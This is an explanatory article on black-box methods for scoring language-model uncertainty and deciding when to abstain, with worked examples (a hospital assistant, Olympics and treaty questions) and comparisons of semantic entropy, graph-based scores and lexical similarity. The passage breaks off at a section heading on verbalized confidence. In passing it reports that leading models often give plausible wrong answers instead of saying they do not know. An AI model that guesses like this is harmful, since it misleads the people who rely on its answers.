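# Black-box uncertainty methods for language models, compared on when to answer and when to abstain

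## Deciding when a language model should not answer

Large language models often produce fluent answers to factual questions even when those answers are guesses. Researchers in uncertainty quantification try to give each answer a numerical score so that doubtful answers can be identified. One direct use of these scores is selective question answering, in which a system answers only when its uncertainty score is below a threshold and otherwise abstains.

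A hospital might give its nurses a software assistant for questions about medicines. A nurse asks how often a patient may have a certain painkiller. The software gets an answer from a commercial language model and computes an uncertainty score, a number that ranks answers by how likely they are to be wrong. If the score is below the threshold the hospital has chosen, the nurse sees the answer. Otherwise, the software withholds it and forwards the question to the pharmacist on duty.

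The hospital example is invented, but its design is common. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) describes abstaining and escalating to a human operator as a safety mechanism for fields such as healthcare, where errors have serious consequences. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) connects the idea to selective classification, the study of classifiers that may refuse an input, which dates back to at least 1970.

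### What the threshold trades away

Coverage and selective accuracy measure how well a language model performs when it can abstain. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. Raising one usually lowers the other.

Suppose the nurses ask ten questions and the model gets six of them right. The six right answers have uncertainty scores of 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.22, 0.31 and 0.52. The four wrong ones have scores of 0.15, 0.45, 0.70 and 0.88. The hospital can then choose among outcomes like these:

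| Threshold | Questions answered | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100% | 60% | 0 |
| 0.60 | 8 | 80% | 75% | 0 |
| 0.40 | 6 | 60% | 83% | 1 |
| 0.20 | 4 | 40% | 75% | 3 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 20% | 100% | 4 |

At an uncertainty threshold of 0.60, the pharmacist receives two questions, both of which the model answered incorrectly. At 0.40 the pharmacist receives four, one of which the model answered correctly. Lowering the threshold to 0.20 makes things worse, because it withholds two more answers, both correct, while the nurses still see the wrong answer at 0.15. That answer could be a consistent error, a wrong answer that the model gives in nearly every sample. To keep it from the nurses, the hospital would have to withhold most of the correct answers too.

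A perfect score would have ranked all four wrong answers above all six right ones, giving 100% selective accuracy at 60% coverage. Abstaining well therefore depends on how a score ranks the answers. If the software multiplied every score by ten, the hospital could multiply its threshold by ten and abstain on the same questions. Lin and colleagues treat overconfidence as a separate problem because a model can state confidences that are all far too high and still rank its answers usefully. Two common metrics, AUROC and the prediction rejection ratio, measure the quality of this ranking. Calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual share of correct answers, matters when a person has to interpret the number.

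### How often leading models guess

A model can also abstain on its own by replying that it does not know. If models did this reliably, there would be little need for a separate uncertainty score. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which uncertain models tended to give plausible false answers instead of stating that they had no valid one.

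Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, tracks this behavior with a set of factual questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. When it launched in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced it with a harder version, v1.1, which removes public questions and questions that had become too easy, adds new questions and fixes ambiguous ones, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

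The measure that bears on abstaining is the hallucination rate, for which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives this formula:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial answers} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The rate covers only questions the model did not answer correctly. A rate of 50% means that it answered half of those questions wrongly when it should have declined, not that half of all its answers are wrong.

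By this measure, the leading models differ widely. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) puts the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. A few weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

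These rates are easier to interpret as coverage and selective accuracy. Artificial Analysis also publishes each model's net score, in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Combining that score with the rates gives both measures. The figures below are approximate and count partial answers as abstentions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
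|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 5% | 63% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 83% | 79% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 91% | 87% |

Opus 5.5 gives more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also more than three times as many wrong ones. That may be acceptable in a trivia game, but it probably isn't in a hospital. Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy of any model on the test, but it also gives a wrong answer, rather than abstaining, on more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. Greater knowledge has left models with fewer questions to guess on, but it hasn't stopped them from guessing.

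The rate also shifts with settings unrelated to the user's tolerance for error. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. If a hospital relies on the model's own refusals, the developer's training and the effort setting determine the balance between answering and abstaining. With a separate uncertainty score, the hospital can set that balance itself.

### What a black-box method can use

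The most obvious source for such a score lies inside the model. A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at every step it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. For a question $x$ and an answer $\mathbf{s}$ with tokens $s_1, s_2, \dots$, this is

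$$C(x, \mathbf{s}) = \prod_i p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x),$$

where $s_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before the $i$-th.

Anyone who runs a model on their own machines can read these probabilities. Customers of a commercial model often cannot, because the provider returns only the generated text, as Vashurin and colleagues note. Lin and colleagues add that even when developers publish the models themselves, many are too large for most people to run.

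A black-box method uses only the text that a model returns, without token probabilities or internal states. White-box methods may use both, and some also need the model's training data. A black-box method may ask the model the same question twenty times, or ask it afterwards how sure it was. The restriction applies only to the model that answers the questions, so the method may also pass the answers to a second model whose probabilities are visible. Lin and colleagues do this with a natural language inference (NLI) model, which judges whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. They argue that the method still counts as black-box because comparing two answers to a question takes much less knowledge than answering it, so the NLI model can be far smaller than the model under study.

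Black-box methods need less access to the model but often more computation. Vashurin and colleagues list 29 methods, ten of them black-box. They rate the computation as high for every black-box method that compares several answers, because each additional answer requires another run of the model. They rate it as low for asking for an answer and a confidence in a single reply.

### Uncertainty about a question, confidence in an answer

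Lin and colleagues distinguish uncertainty from confidence, though people often treat "uncertain" and "not confident" as synonyms, as does much of the research. Uncertainty, written $U(x)$, describes how widely the model's possible answers to a question $x$ spread. Confidence, written $C(x, \mathbf{s})$, also depends on a particular answer $\mathbf{s}$. In their example, a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the variance $\sigma^2$ measures uncertainty. A suitable confidence for a single predicted value $y$ is $-|y-\mu|/\sigma$, which falls as $y$ moves away from the mean.

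In the hospital, suppose the software puts the nurse's question to the model ten times, with some random variation in each run. Seven of the sampled answers give an interval of six hours and three give eight. The standard measure of spread is entropy,

$$U(x) = -\sum_{\mathbf{s}} p(\mathbf{s} \mid x) \log p(\mathbf{s} \mid x),$$

which here comes to about 0.61 with natural logarithms. Ten identical answers would give 0, and an even split 0.69. The question has this one uncertainty value whichever answer the nurse ends up seeing. Confidence, if the software takes it to be the share of samples that agree, is 0.7 for six hours and 0.3 for eight.

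If the software shows the first answer it receives, that will be the eight-hour answer in three cases out of ten, and a score for the question alone cannot identify those cases as worse. In their experiments, Lin and colleagues found that confidence more reliably indicated whether a given response was correct. Uncertainty is still the natural choice when the system has to decide about the question as a whole, before it has chosen an answer.

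Spread can also have causes other than ignorance. Lin and colleagues give the example of asking, in 2023, when the Philadelphia Eagles won their latest Super Bowl. Both 2017 and 2018 are defensible, because the team won the 2017 season's final in February 2018. Researchers call this kind of spread aleatoric uncertainty. It comes from the question or the data, and no amount of training would remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and Kang and colleagues tie hallucination to it.

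Most methods measure total uncertainty, which combines the effects of the question's open-endedness and the model's lack of knowledge. Lin and colleagues defend this by arguing that if the questions are about equally open-ended, ranking them by total uncertainty should still roughly rank them by how much the model does not know. A hospital assistant that handles both "What is the maximum daily dose?" and "What could explain this rash?" does not meet this condition, and a single threshold may send the pharmacist many rash questions that the model had answered well.

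### Three kinds of signal

With only text to work from, a score can draw on three things:

- **Disagreement in meaning.** The software collects several sampled answers and checks, usually with an NLI model, how far they differ in what they assert.
- **Overlap in wording.** The software counts the words or word sequences that the sampled answers share, which is fast and needs no second model.
- **Stated confidence.** The software asks the model for a probability, or a phrase such as "fairly sure", alongside its answer.

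Shared wording can be a poor guide to whether two answers mean the same thing. "Every six hours" and "four times a day" have no words in common but describe the same schedule. "This is safe with alcohol" and "this is not safe with alcohol" differ by only one word, and Lin and colleagues name negation as a weakness of simple word overlap. Stated confidence doesn't require comparing answers, but it depends on the model's ability to report how reliable its answer is.

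Methods can also combine these signals. Repeated verbalization, for example, prompts the model several times for an answer and a confidence, then averages the confidences of the answers that agree, so the result depends on both agreement and stated confidence.

### The test sets

To compare scores, researchers need questions with known answers. Lin and colleagues chose question answering for this reason: judging completely open-ended writing would take expensive human evaluation. Six collections recur in the comparisons:

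- **TriviaQA** consists of quiz questions with short factual answers.
- **CoQA** consists of conversations about a short passage, in which later questions often depend on earlier ones.
- **HotpotQA** asks questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article.
- **MMLU** is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, covering 57 subjects.
- **TruthfulQA** has 817 questions on which popular misconceptions invite a false answer.
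- **GSM8K** contains about 8,500 school-level word problems in arithmetic, each of which takes several steps and ends in a single number.

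## Measuring disagreement between sampled answers

When a language model lacks a fact, it often makes one up, and on a second try it may make up a different one. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The same prompt sometimes produces the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect KRAS G12D. They call such arbitrary errors confabulations and use the variation between samples to detect them.

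Disagreement is only indirect evidence of error. Using it relies on the assumption, stated in *SIMBA UQ* (Bhattacharjya, Ganesan and colleagues, 2025), that an answer is more likely to be wrong the more it differs from the other samples. This often holds, but it fails when a model makes the same mistake in every sample.

### From samples to a score

Most of the scores in this family follow a procedure that Lin and colleagues set out and Vashurin and colleagues adopt:

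1. The software puts the question to the model $K$ times and collects the answers $\mathbf{s}_1, \dots, \mathbf{s}_K$.
2. It compares every answer with every other and fills in a $K \times K$ matrix $S$. The entry $S_{ij}$ is the similarity of answers $i$ and $j$, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same).
3. It reduces the matrix to one number.

Each step involves choices, and two invented examples show how much they matter. Suppose someone asks a model which city hosted the 1996 Summer Olympics, and the five sampled answers are "Atlanta", "Atlanta, Georgia", "The city of Atlanta", "Athens" and "Atlanta". Suppose someone else asks when two states signed a little-known treaty, and all five samples read "The treaty was signed in" followed by a different year each time.

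A person who saw both sets of answers would trust the model on the Olympics but not on the treaty, so a good uncertainty score should be lower for the Olympics question.

### Drawing the answers

Temperature controls how random the model's choice of each token is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so it should give the same answer $K$ times. Lin and colleagues point out that this makes all their scores useless. The documentation of one software package for these methods, CVS Health's *Black-Box Scorers*, therefore specifies a non-zero temperature.

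It is less clear how far above zero the temperature should be. A higher temperature makes the samples more varied, so they cover more of the model's possible answers, but it also makes each sample less accurate. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, found the best balance at 0.5, using TriviaQA and OPT, a family of openly available models from 2022. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, found that 0.5 was too low and 2.0 too high for Llama-3.1-8B on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They used 1.0 in their main experiments, as did Farquhar and colleagues, who did not find their method particularly sensitive to the details of sampling. A value from a published comparison is a starting point for tuning, because the same temperature can produce very different amounts of variation in two models if one model's probabilities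 were more concentrated before rescaling.

Bhattacharjya and colleagues draw samples at six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5, and suggest that the more random samples can be used just to assess the less random ones. Other methods also reword the question between samples. Wang and Zhang (2026) explain in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* that a change in the answer after a harmless rewording suggests a gap in the model's knowledge.

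Increasing the number of samples $K$ makes the score more precise but takes more compute. Lin and colleagues used 20 by default but got useful scores with only three. Kuhn and colleagues used ten, as did Farquhar and colleagues, and Nguyen and colleagues saw little improvement beyond about ten at low temperatures. Wang and Zhang used five, and so did Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) in *When Models Hesitate*.

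With five samples, a score based on group sizes can take only seven values, because there are only seven possible combinations of group sizes, from all five answers together to all five apart. Arana and colleagues argue that this is enough for structured tasks, because most of the information lies in whether the samples agree completely. But having so few values limits the choice of threshold. If 70% of a hospital's questions produce five matching answers, those questions all tie at the lowest uncertainty score, and the hospital cannot choose a coverage of 50% without breaking the ties at random.

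The software can show the user one of the samples or the most common answer. Wang and Zhang note that many methods instead generate the displayed answer separately, at a low temperature, and use the samples only to compute the score. In that case it makes sense to compare each sample with the displayed answer, as the scorers in CVS Health's package do.

### Comparing the wording

The simplest way to compare two answers is to count the words they share. Jaccard similarity treats each answer as a set of words and divides the number of words in both by the number of words in either:

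$$J(\mathbf{s}_i, \mathbf{s}_j) = \frac{|\mathbf{s}_i \cap \mathbf{s}_j|}{|\mathbf{s}_i \cup \mathbf{s}_j|}$$

"Atlanta" and "Atlanta, Georgia" have one word in common out of two, so their similarity is 0.5. The full matrix for the Olympics question looks like this:

| | Atlanta | Atlanta, Georgia | The city of Atlanta | Athens | Atlanta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Atlanta** | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
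| **Atlanta, Georgia** | 0.50 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 |
| **The city of Atlanta** | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| **Athens** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Atlanta** | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

Jaccard ignores word order, so "Smith sued Jones" and "Jones sued Smith" count as identical. ROUGE-L and BLEU take order into account. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and relates its length to the lengths of the two texts. BLEU counts how many of one text's word sequences, usually one to four words long, also occur in the other, and it penalizes texts that are too short. BLEU suits full sentences better than one-word answers, which have no multi-word sequences to match.

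Two of the treaty answers share five of their six words, so they score as similar on Jaccard (0.71), ROUGE-L (0.83) and BLEU (0.76).

To get one number for the question, the software can average the similarity over all pairs of different answers:

$$\text{LexSim}(x) = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \text{sim}(\mathbf{s}_i, \mathbf{s}_j)$$

This is mean pairwise lexical similarity, and subtracting it from one gives an uncertainty score. The idea comes from machine translation, where Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, aimed to predict the quality of a translation without a human reference translation. They produced several translations of each sentence by randomly switching off parts of the network, a technique called dropout, and compared them using Meteor, another measure of overlap. Dropout requires access to the model,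 so their version was not a black-box method. Kuhn and colleagues adapted the idea to question answering, using ordinary sampling and ROUGE-L.

For the Olympics question, the ten pairs have a mean Jaccard similarity of 0.27, which gives a lexical uncertainty of 0.73. For the treaty question, every pair has a similarity of 0.71, so the uncertainty is 0.29. The score ranks the two questions in the wrong order. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would abstain on the Olympics question and answer the treaty question with a year that the model almost certainly made up.

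Much of this error comes from the form of the answers. If the prompt had asked for only the name of the city and only the year, the samples would have been "Atlanta" four times and "Athens" once, and five bare years. Lexical uncertainty would be 0.4 for the Olympics and 1.0 for the treaty, which is the right order. Arana and colleagues use a stricter version. They extract the option letter from answers to multiple-choice questions and the final number from answers to arithmetic problems, treat 26 and 26.00 as equal, and look for exact matches. They note that for such answers, grouping by exact match is equivalent to grouping by meaning.

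Answers can also be compared by their wording. Bhattacharjya and colleagues report that, in their experience, measures that treat answers as sets of tokens suit consistency-based methods best. They add that similarity of meaning isn't the main concern in some tasks, such as code generation.

### Comparing the meaning

Comparing free-form answers requires recognizing paraphrases. Kuhn and colleagues proposed treating two answers as having the same meaning if each entails the other. The test has to run in both directions because entailment can hold in only one. For example, "It happened on 1 October 1998" entails "It happened in 1998", but not the other way round.

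An NLI model makes these judgments by assigning each pair of texts a probability for each of the labels entailment, neutral and contradiction. Kuhn and colleagues put the question in front of both answers before comparing them. The word "Paris" on its own is not a statement and cannot entail anything, but after "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris".

Their NLI model was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeBERTa. They checked it against 300 generated answers that they had labeled by hand, and its judgments were correct 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Farquhar and colleagues also tried general-purpose language models as judges and settled on GPT-3.5, whose judgments agreed well with human raters' judgments.

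The software can use the NLI output in two ways. It can turn each pair into a yes-or-no decision and form clusters of answers with the same meaning. It can also keep the probabilities as graded similarities. Lin and colleagues do this by averaging the two directions,

$$S_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(p_{\text{entail}}(\mathbf{s}_i, \mathbf{s}_j) + p_{\text{entail}}(\mathbf{s}_j, \mathbf{s}_i)\big).$$

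This rule would give the two answers about 1998 a similarity of about 0.5, whereas the yes-or-no test would put them in separate clusters.

Using one minus the probability of contradiction as the similarity worked less well than using the probability of entailment. In one example of the problem, the model was asked why the plague that struck ancient Athens was so devastating, and its sampled answers included "a large flock of birds" and "because they were". Most of the answers were poor, but they did not contradict each other, so the contradiction-based uncertainty score was low. The entailment-based score was high because the answers did not support each other either.

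### Turning the matrix into one number

Suppose the NLI model classifies every pair correctly and returns only 0 or 1. On the Olympics question, the four Atlanta answers match each other and "Athens" matches only itself. On the treaty question, each answer matches only itself. The scores differ in how they summarize these two patterns.

**Number of semantic sets.** The simplest score is the number of clusters, which is 2 for the Olympics and 5 for the treaty. The software goes through the answers in order, compares each with one member of every existing cluster, and starts a new cluster if none matches. Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers per TriviaQA question and found that the largest OPT model they tested gave 1.89 distinct answers on average when it was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. The count ignores the size of the clusters, so five samples split four to one and five split three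 to two both score 2, although the second split shows more disagreement.

**Semantic entropy.** This score takes the cluster sizes into account. In the original version by Kuhn and colleagues, the probability of a cluster comes from the token probabilities of its answers. Farquhar and colleagues added a discrete version for black-box models, which uses the share of samples in each cluster instead. For clusters $C_1, \dots, C_M$,

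$$U_{\text{SE}}(x) = -\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|C_m|}{K} \log \frac{|C_m|}{K}.$$

They report that it performs about as well as the original. For the Olympics question, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.50 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). For the treaty question, the entropy is $\log 5$, or 1.61 nats, the highest value possible with five samples. A three-to-two split would give 0.67 nats.

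**Degree score (Deg).** Lin and colleagues treat the answers as points in a network, linked by their similarities. The degree of an answer is the sum of its row in the matrix, $D_{ii} = \sum_j S_{ij}$, so an answer that resembles many others has a high degree. The score is one minus the average entry of the whole matrix:

$$U_{\text{Deg}}(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K} D_{ii}$$

The Olympics matrix contains 17 ones among its 25 entries, so Deg is $1 - 17/25 = 0.32$. The treaty matrix contains only the five ones on its diagonal, so Deg is 0.80. With perfect 0/1 judgments, Deg is the chance that two answers picked at random from the samples, with repetition allowed, mean different things.

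With the same similarity measure, Deg and mean lexical similarity differ only in whether the average includes each answer's comparison with itself. Including it multiplies the uncertainty by $(K-1)/K$, so the two methods rank questions identically when they use the same number of samples. If a published table lists both "lexical similarity" and "Deg with Jaccard", any gap between them comes from the choice of overlap measure, such as ROUGE-L instead of Jaccard.

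**Sum of eigenvalues (EigV).** This score, also from Lin and colleagues, is a continuous version of the number of clusters. It uses the graph Laplacian, a matrix that describes how well connected a network is:

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} S D^{-1/2}, \qquad U_{\text{EigV}}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(0, 1 - \lambda_k)$$

Here $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_K$ are the eigenvalues of $L$. By a standard theorem, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of separate groups in the network. Each zero eigenvalue adds 1 to the score, so with perfect judgments EigV is 2 for the Olympics and 5 for the treaty. With graded similarities, the groups are rarely fully separate, and small nonzero eigenvalues add fractions. In one of their examples, ten answers about which rock group Roger Waters belonged to gave an EigV slightly above 2, while ten about the cause of the singer Kathleen Ferrier's death gave almost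 6.

**Eccentricity (Ecc).** The eigenvectors of the same Laplacian can serve as coordinates, which place similar answers close together. If $\mathbf{v}_j$ is the position of answer $j$ according to the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, and $\bar{\mathbf{v}}$ is the average position, then

$$U_{\text{Ecc}}(x) = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \lVert \mathbf{v}_j - \bar{\mathbf{v}} \rVert^2}.$$

Ecc is 1 for the Olympics and 2 for the treaty when the number of eigenvectors equals the number of clusters. Wang and Zhang use a slightly different formula, the average distance from the center, so values from the two papers are not interchangeable.

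| Uncertainty score | Olympics question | Treaty question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − mean Jaccard similarity | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| Number of semantic sets | 2 | 5 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.50 | 1.61 |
| Deg (meaning) | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| EigV (meaning) | 2 | 5 |
| Ecc (meaning) | 1 | 2 |

The treaty question has the higher uncertainty under every score based on meaning and the lower uncertainty under the score based on wording. In this example, whether the software compares meaning or wording matters far more than how it reduces the comparisons to a single score.

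Deg and Ecc can also assign a confidence to each answer, which the number of sets and EigV cannot. Deg uses the answer's average similarity to all the samples, $C_{\text{Deg}}(x, \mathbf{s}_j) = D_{jj}/K$. On the Olympics question, this gives 0.8 for each Atlanta answer and 0.2 for "Athens".

Jaccard similarity does better at this narrower task. It gives "Atlanta" 0.55, "Atlanta, Georgia" 0.44, "The city of Atlanta" 0.34 and "Athens" 0.20, so the wrong answer ranks last. It works poorly when one threshold has to cover several questions, because each of the five treaty answers gets 0.77, higher than even "Atlanta". Comparing wording can therefore be good enough for choosing among answers to one question but a poor basis for abstaining.

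### Graded meanings and longer answers

Semantic entropy treats any two clusters as equally different. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) object in *Kernel Language Entropy* that this puts "apple" as far from "granny smith" as from "house". In their main example, two models each give ten answers that fall into three clusters, and the cluster sizes are the same for both models. Semantic entropy is therefore also the same, but uncertainty should be lower for the model whose clusters are closely related than for the one whose clusters have little to do with each other.

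Their solution, kernel language entropy, keeps the graded similarities. The software builds a network from the NLI probabilities and converts it into a heat kernel, $e^{-tL}$, with $L = D - S$ this time. The name comes from physics: the kernel describes how heat placed on one answer would spread to the others along the links in a time $t$. After rescaling, the kernel's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ add up to 1, like probabilities, and the score is their entropy:

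$$U_{\text{KLE}}(x) = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$$

Nikitin and colleagues prove that this generalizes semantic entropy. For the Olympics question, dividing the 0/1 matrix by five gives a kernel whose non-zero eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.2. These are the shares of the two clusters, so the entropy is again 0.50. To get the extra detail, the user must also choose $t$, and the score collapses towards zero if $t$ is too large.

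Nguyen and colleagues start from a related weakness in discrete semantic entropy. As answers get longer, fewer of them count as equivalent, and once every answer has its own cluster, the entropy is always $\log K$. It then can't distinguish five loosely related answers from five that have nothing in common. They found that newer models tend to give longer answers, about four or five words on their question sets compared with 2.3 for Llama 2 7B, and that on SQuAD the number of clusters closely tracked answer length.

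Their score, semantic nearest neighbor entropy (SNNE), does without clusters:

$$U_{\text{SNNE}}(x) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp\!\left(\frac{f(\mathbf{s}_i, \mathbf{s}_j)}{\tau}\right)$$

The function $f$ is any measure of similarity and $\tau$ is a scale factor. The exponential gives the most weight to an answer's closest matches, so one odd sample affects the result less than it would affect a plain average. SNNE is usually negative, and values closer to zero mean more uncertainty.

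SNNE does not solve the problem of wording, because $f$ may be an overlap measure. With ROUGE-L and $\tau = 1$, the Olympics question scores −2.15 and the treaty question −2.48, which is the wrong order again. Wang and Zhang use entailment probabilities for $f$ instead. Readers of a comparison that includes SNNE therefore need to know which similarity measure it used.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) points out that SNNE and kernel language entropy, as their developers implement them, do not estimate the entropy of the model's true distribution over meanings, despite their names. This makes little difference for abstention, where only the ranking of the scores matters, but the values should not be read as semantic entropies.

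All the scores so far treat an answer as a single claim. A paragraph may contain nine true sentences and one false one. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) handles this by checking one response sentence by sentence against the other samples. In the NLI version that Wang and Zhang describe, the score of a sentence $o$ is the average probability that a sample contradicts it:

$$U(x, o) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_{\text{contra}}(\mathbf{s}_i, o)$$

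This version leaves out the neutral label and splits the probability between entailment and contradiction. According to *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024), other versions compare texts by word sequences, by BERTScore (a similarity measure based on a language model) or by answers to generated questions, and one prompts a language model to judge. *SelfCheckGPT* reports that the prompting version was clearly the best but requires a lot of computation. The tests used only 238 passages by GPT-3, most of them about individual people.

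For long texts, Farquhar and colleagues split a biography into separate factual claims and have a language model write questions that each claim could answer. The original model then answers each question three more times, and they compute semantic entropy over those answers and the claim. This avoids comparing whole regenerated texts, which can differ without disagreeing about the facts, as when one describes a person's family and another their career.

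### What Lin and colleagues found

Lin and colleagues ran the first large test of several of these scores. They used TriviaQA, CoQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, with four models: OPT, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and GPT-3.5. Each model answered every question 20 times. They summarized each score by the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which is roughly the selective accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage. These are their results for LLaMA 2, in percent, with entailment as the similarity for Deg, EigV and Ecc:

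| Score | TriviaQA | CoQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 76.2 | 78.7 | 44.1 |
| Number of semantic sets | 91.4 | 83.7 | 57.6 |
| Lexical similarity (ROUGE-L) | 91.7 | 89.3 | 61.9 |
| Deg | 93.1 | 90.2 | 63.4 |
| EigV | 93.1 | 90.2 | 63.6 |
| Ecc | 93.1 | 90.0 | 63.4 |
| Semantic entropy (white-box) | 94.0 | 89.3 | 62.4 |
| Perfect order | 96.5 | 96.9 | 77.6 |

Deg, EigV and Ecc perform almost identically. Lin and colleagues concluded that the choice among them matters less than the choice of similarity measure, which fits the two-question example. Counting clusters did worst on all three datasets, and especially badly on CoQA.

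Lexical similarity came within two points of the scores based on meaning. The gap was wider for the older LLaMA on TriviaQA, where Deg scored 85.3 and lexical similarity scored 80.3. For that model, answering only the half of the questions with the lowest Deg scores raised accuracy from 62% to about 90%.

These results are weak evidence about which score works best with a current model. The models tested date from 2022 and 2023, and their answers to such questions were often short phrases, where similar wording usually goes with similar meaning. GPT-3.5 also graded all the answers, including its own, although a manual check found its grades about 95% accurate. The experiments did show that methods using only the text of the answers can make useful decisions about when to abstain, sometimes better than methods with access to token probabilities.

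### When the comparison goes wrong

Comparing five sampled answers with each other requires an NLI model to judge ten pairs. If the model is 92.7% accurate and its errors are independent, all ten judgments will be correct for only 47% of questions.

How much a mistake matters depends on the score. Suppose the NLI model decides that "Atlanta" does not entail "Atlanta, Georgia", since there are other Atlantas, and judges everything else correctly, including the reverse direction. The two answers then fail the yes-or-no test, and their graded similarity drops from 1 to 0.5. The uncertainty scores for the Olympics question change as follows:

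| Score | Correct judgments | With the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Number of semantic sets | 2 | 3 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Deg | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| EigV | 2 | 2.21 |

Semantic entropy nearly doubles because "Atlanta, Georgia" forms its own cluster. Deg and EigV rise less because they still count half of its match with "Atlanta" and all of its match with "The city of Atlanta". Clustering assumes that equivalence is transitive, so that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Lin and colleagues point out that NLI judgments need not be transitive, which was one reason they preferred graded scores.

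An NLI model's judgment that two answers differ can be defensible but unhelpful. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and others only the year. The software put them in separate clusters and flagged a correct answer as a probable confabulation. Whether a date and a year count as the same answer depends on what the person asking needs, and the NLI model has no information about that.

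Treating different answers as the same is the more dangerous error, because it lets wrong answers through. Overlap measures give a high similarity to two sentences that differ only in a dose (50 or 500 milligrams) or a treaty year (1848 or 1849). Comparing meaning is supposed to prevent this, but Wang and Zhang warn that answers can be similar in meaning and still differ in crucial details. When an answer depends on a number, extracting the number and checking for an exact match is safer than using either kind of similarity.

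### Consistent errors

Better comparisons can reduce these mistakes, but they can't help with consistent errors, the wrong answers that a model gives in nearly every sample. Farquhar and colleagues name several causes, including common misconceptions in the training data and systematic failures of reasoning, and say that their method does not address these errors.

Any score computed from the similarity matrix alone gives a unanimous wrong answer the same value as a unanimous right one. Suppose all five samples say that the treaty dates from 1848. Every entry of the matrix is 1, so lexical uncertainty, semantic entropy and Deg are all 0, and EigV is 1, its minimum. These values are the same whether the correct year is 1848 or 1856. Drawing more samples or using a better NLI model doesn't change this.

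The same holds when the samples are nearly unanimous. If the model had answered "Athens" four times and "Atlanta" once, semantic entropy would still be 0.50 and Deg 0.32. These scores measure how the samples divide into groups, and nothing in the matrix shows which group is right.

Disagreement between sampled answers does not reveal errors that a model repeats consistently, so its usefulness depends on how common those errors are. Farquhar and colleagues argued that confabulations, which are errors that vary between samples, were a main category of error in the models they tested. Their evidence was that semantic entropy outperformed a classifier trained on the model's internal states, which can in principle detect other kinds of error too. The share of errors that are consistent can be different in stronger models.

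Detecting a consistent error requires information from outside the samples, such as from a second model that is unlikely to share the mistake. Wang and Zhang cite research in which checking answers against another model added useful information even when that model was weaker.

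## Asking the model how confident it is

Verbalized confidence is a number or phrase that a model gives when asked how sure it is of an answer. If a model gives the same wrong treaty date in all five samples, comparing them cannot reveal the error, but the model may still report only 60% confidence when asked. Verbalized confidence can therefore separate two questions on which the samples agree equally well, and it can require only one reply. A model may state low confidence and answer anyway, so the software still has to apply the abstention threshold.

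### Six ways of asking

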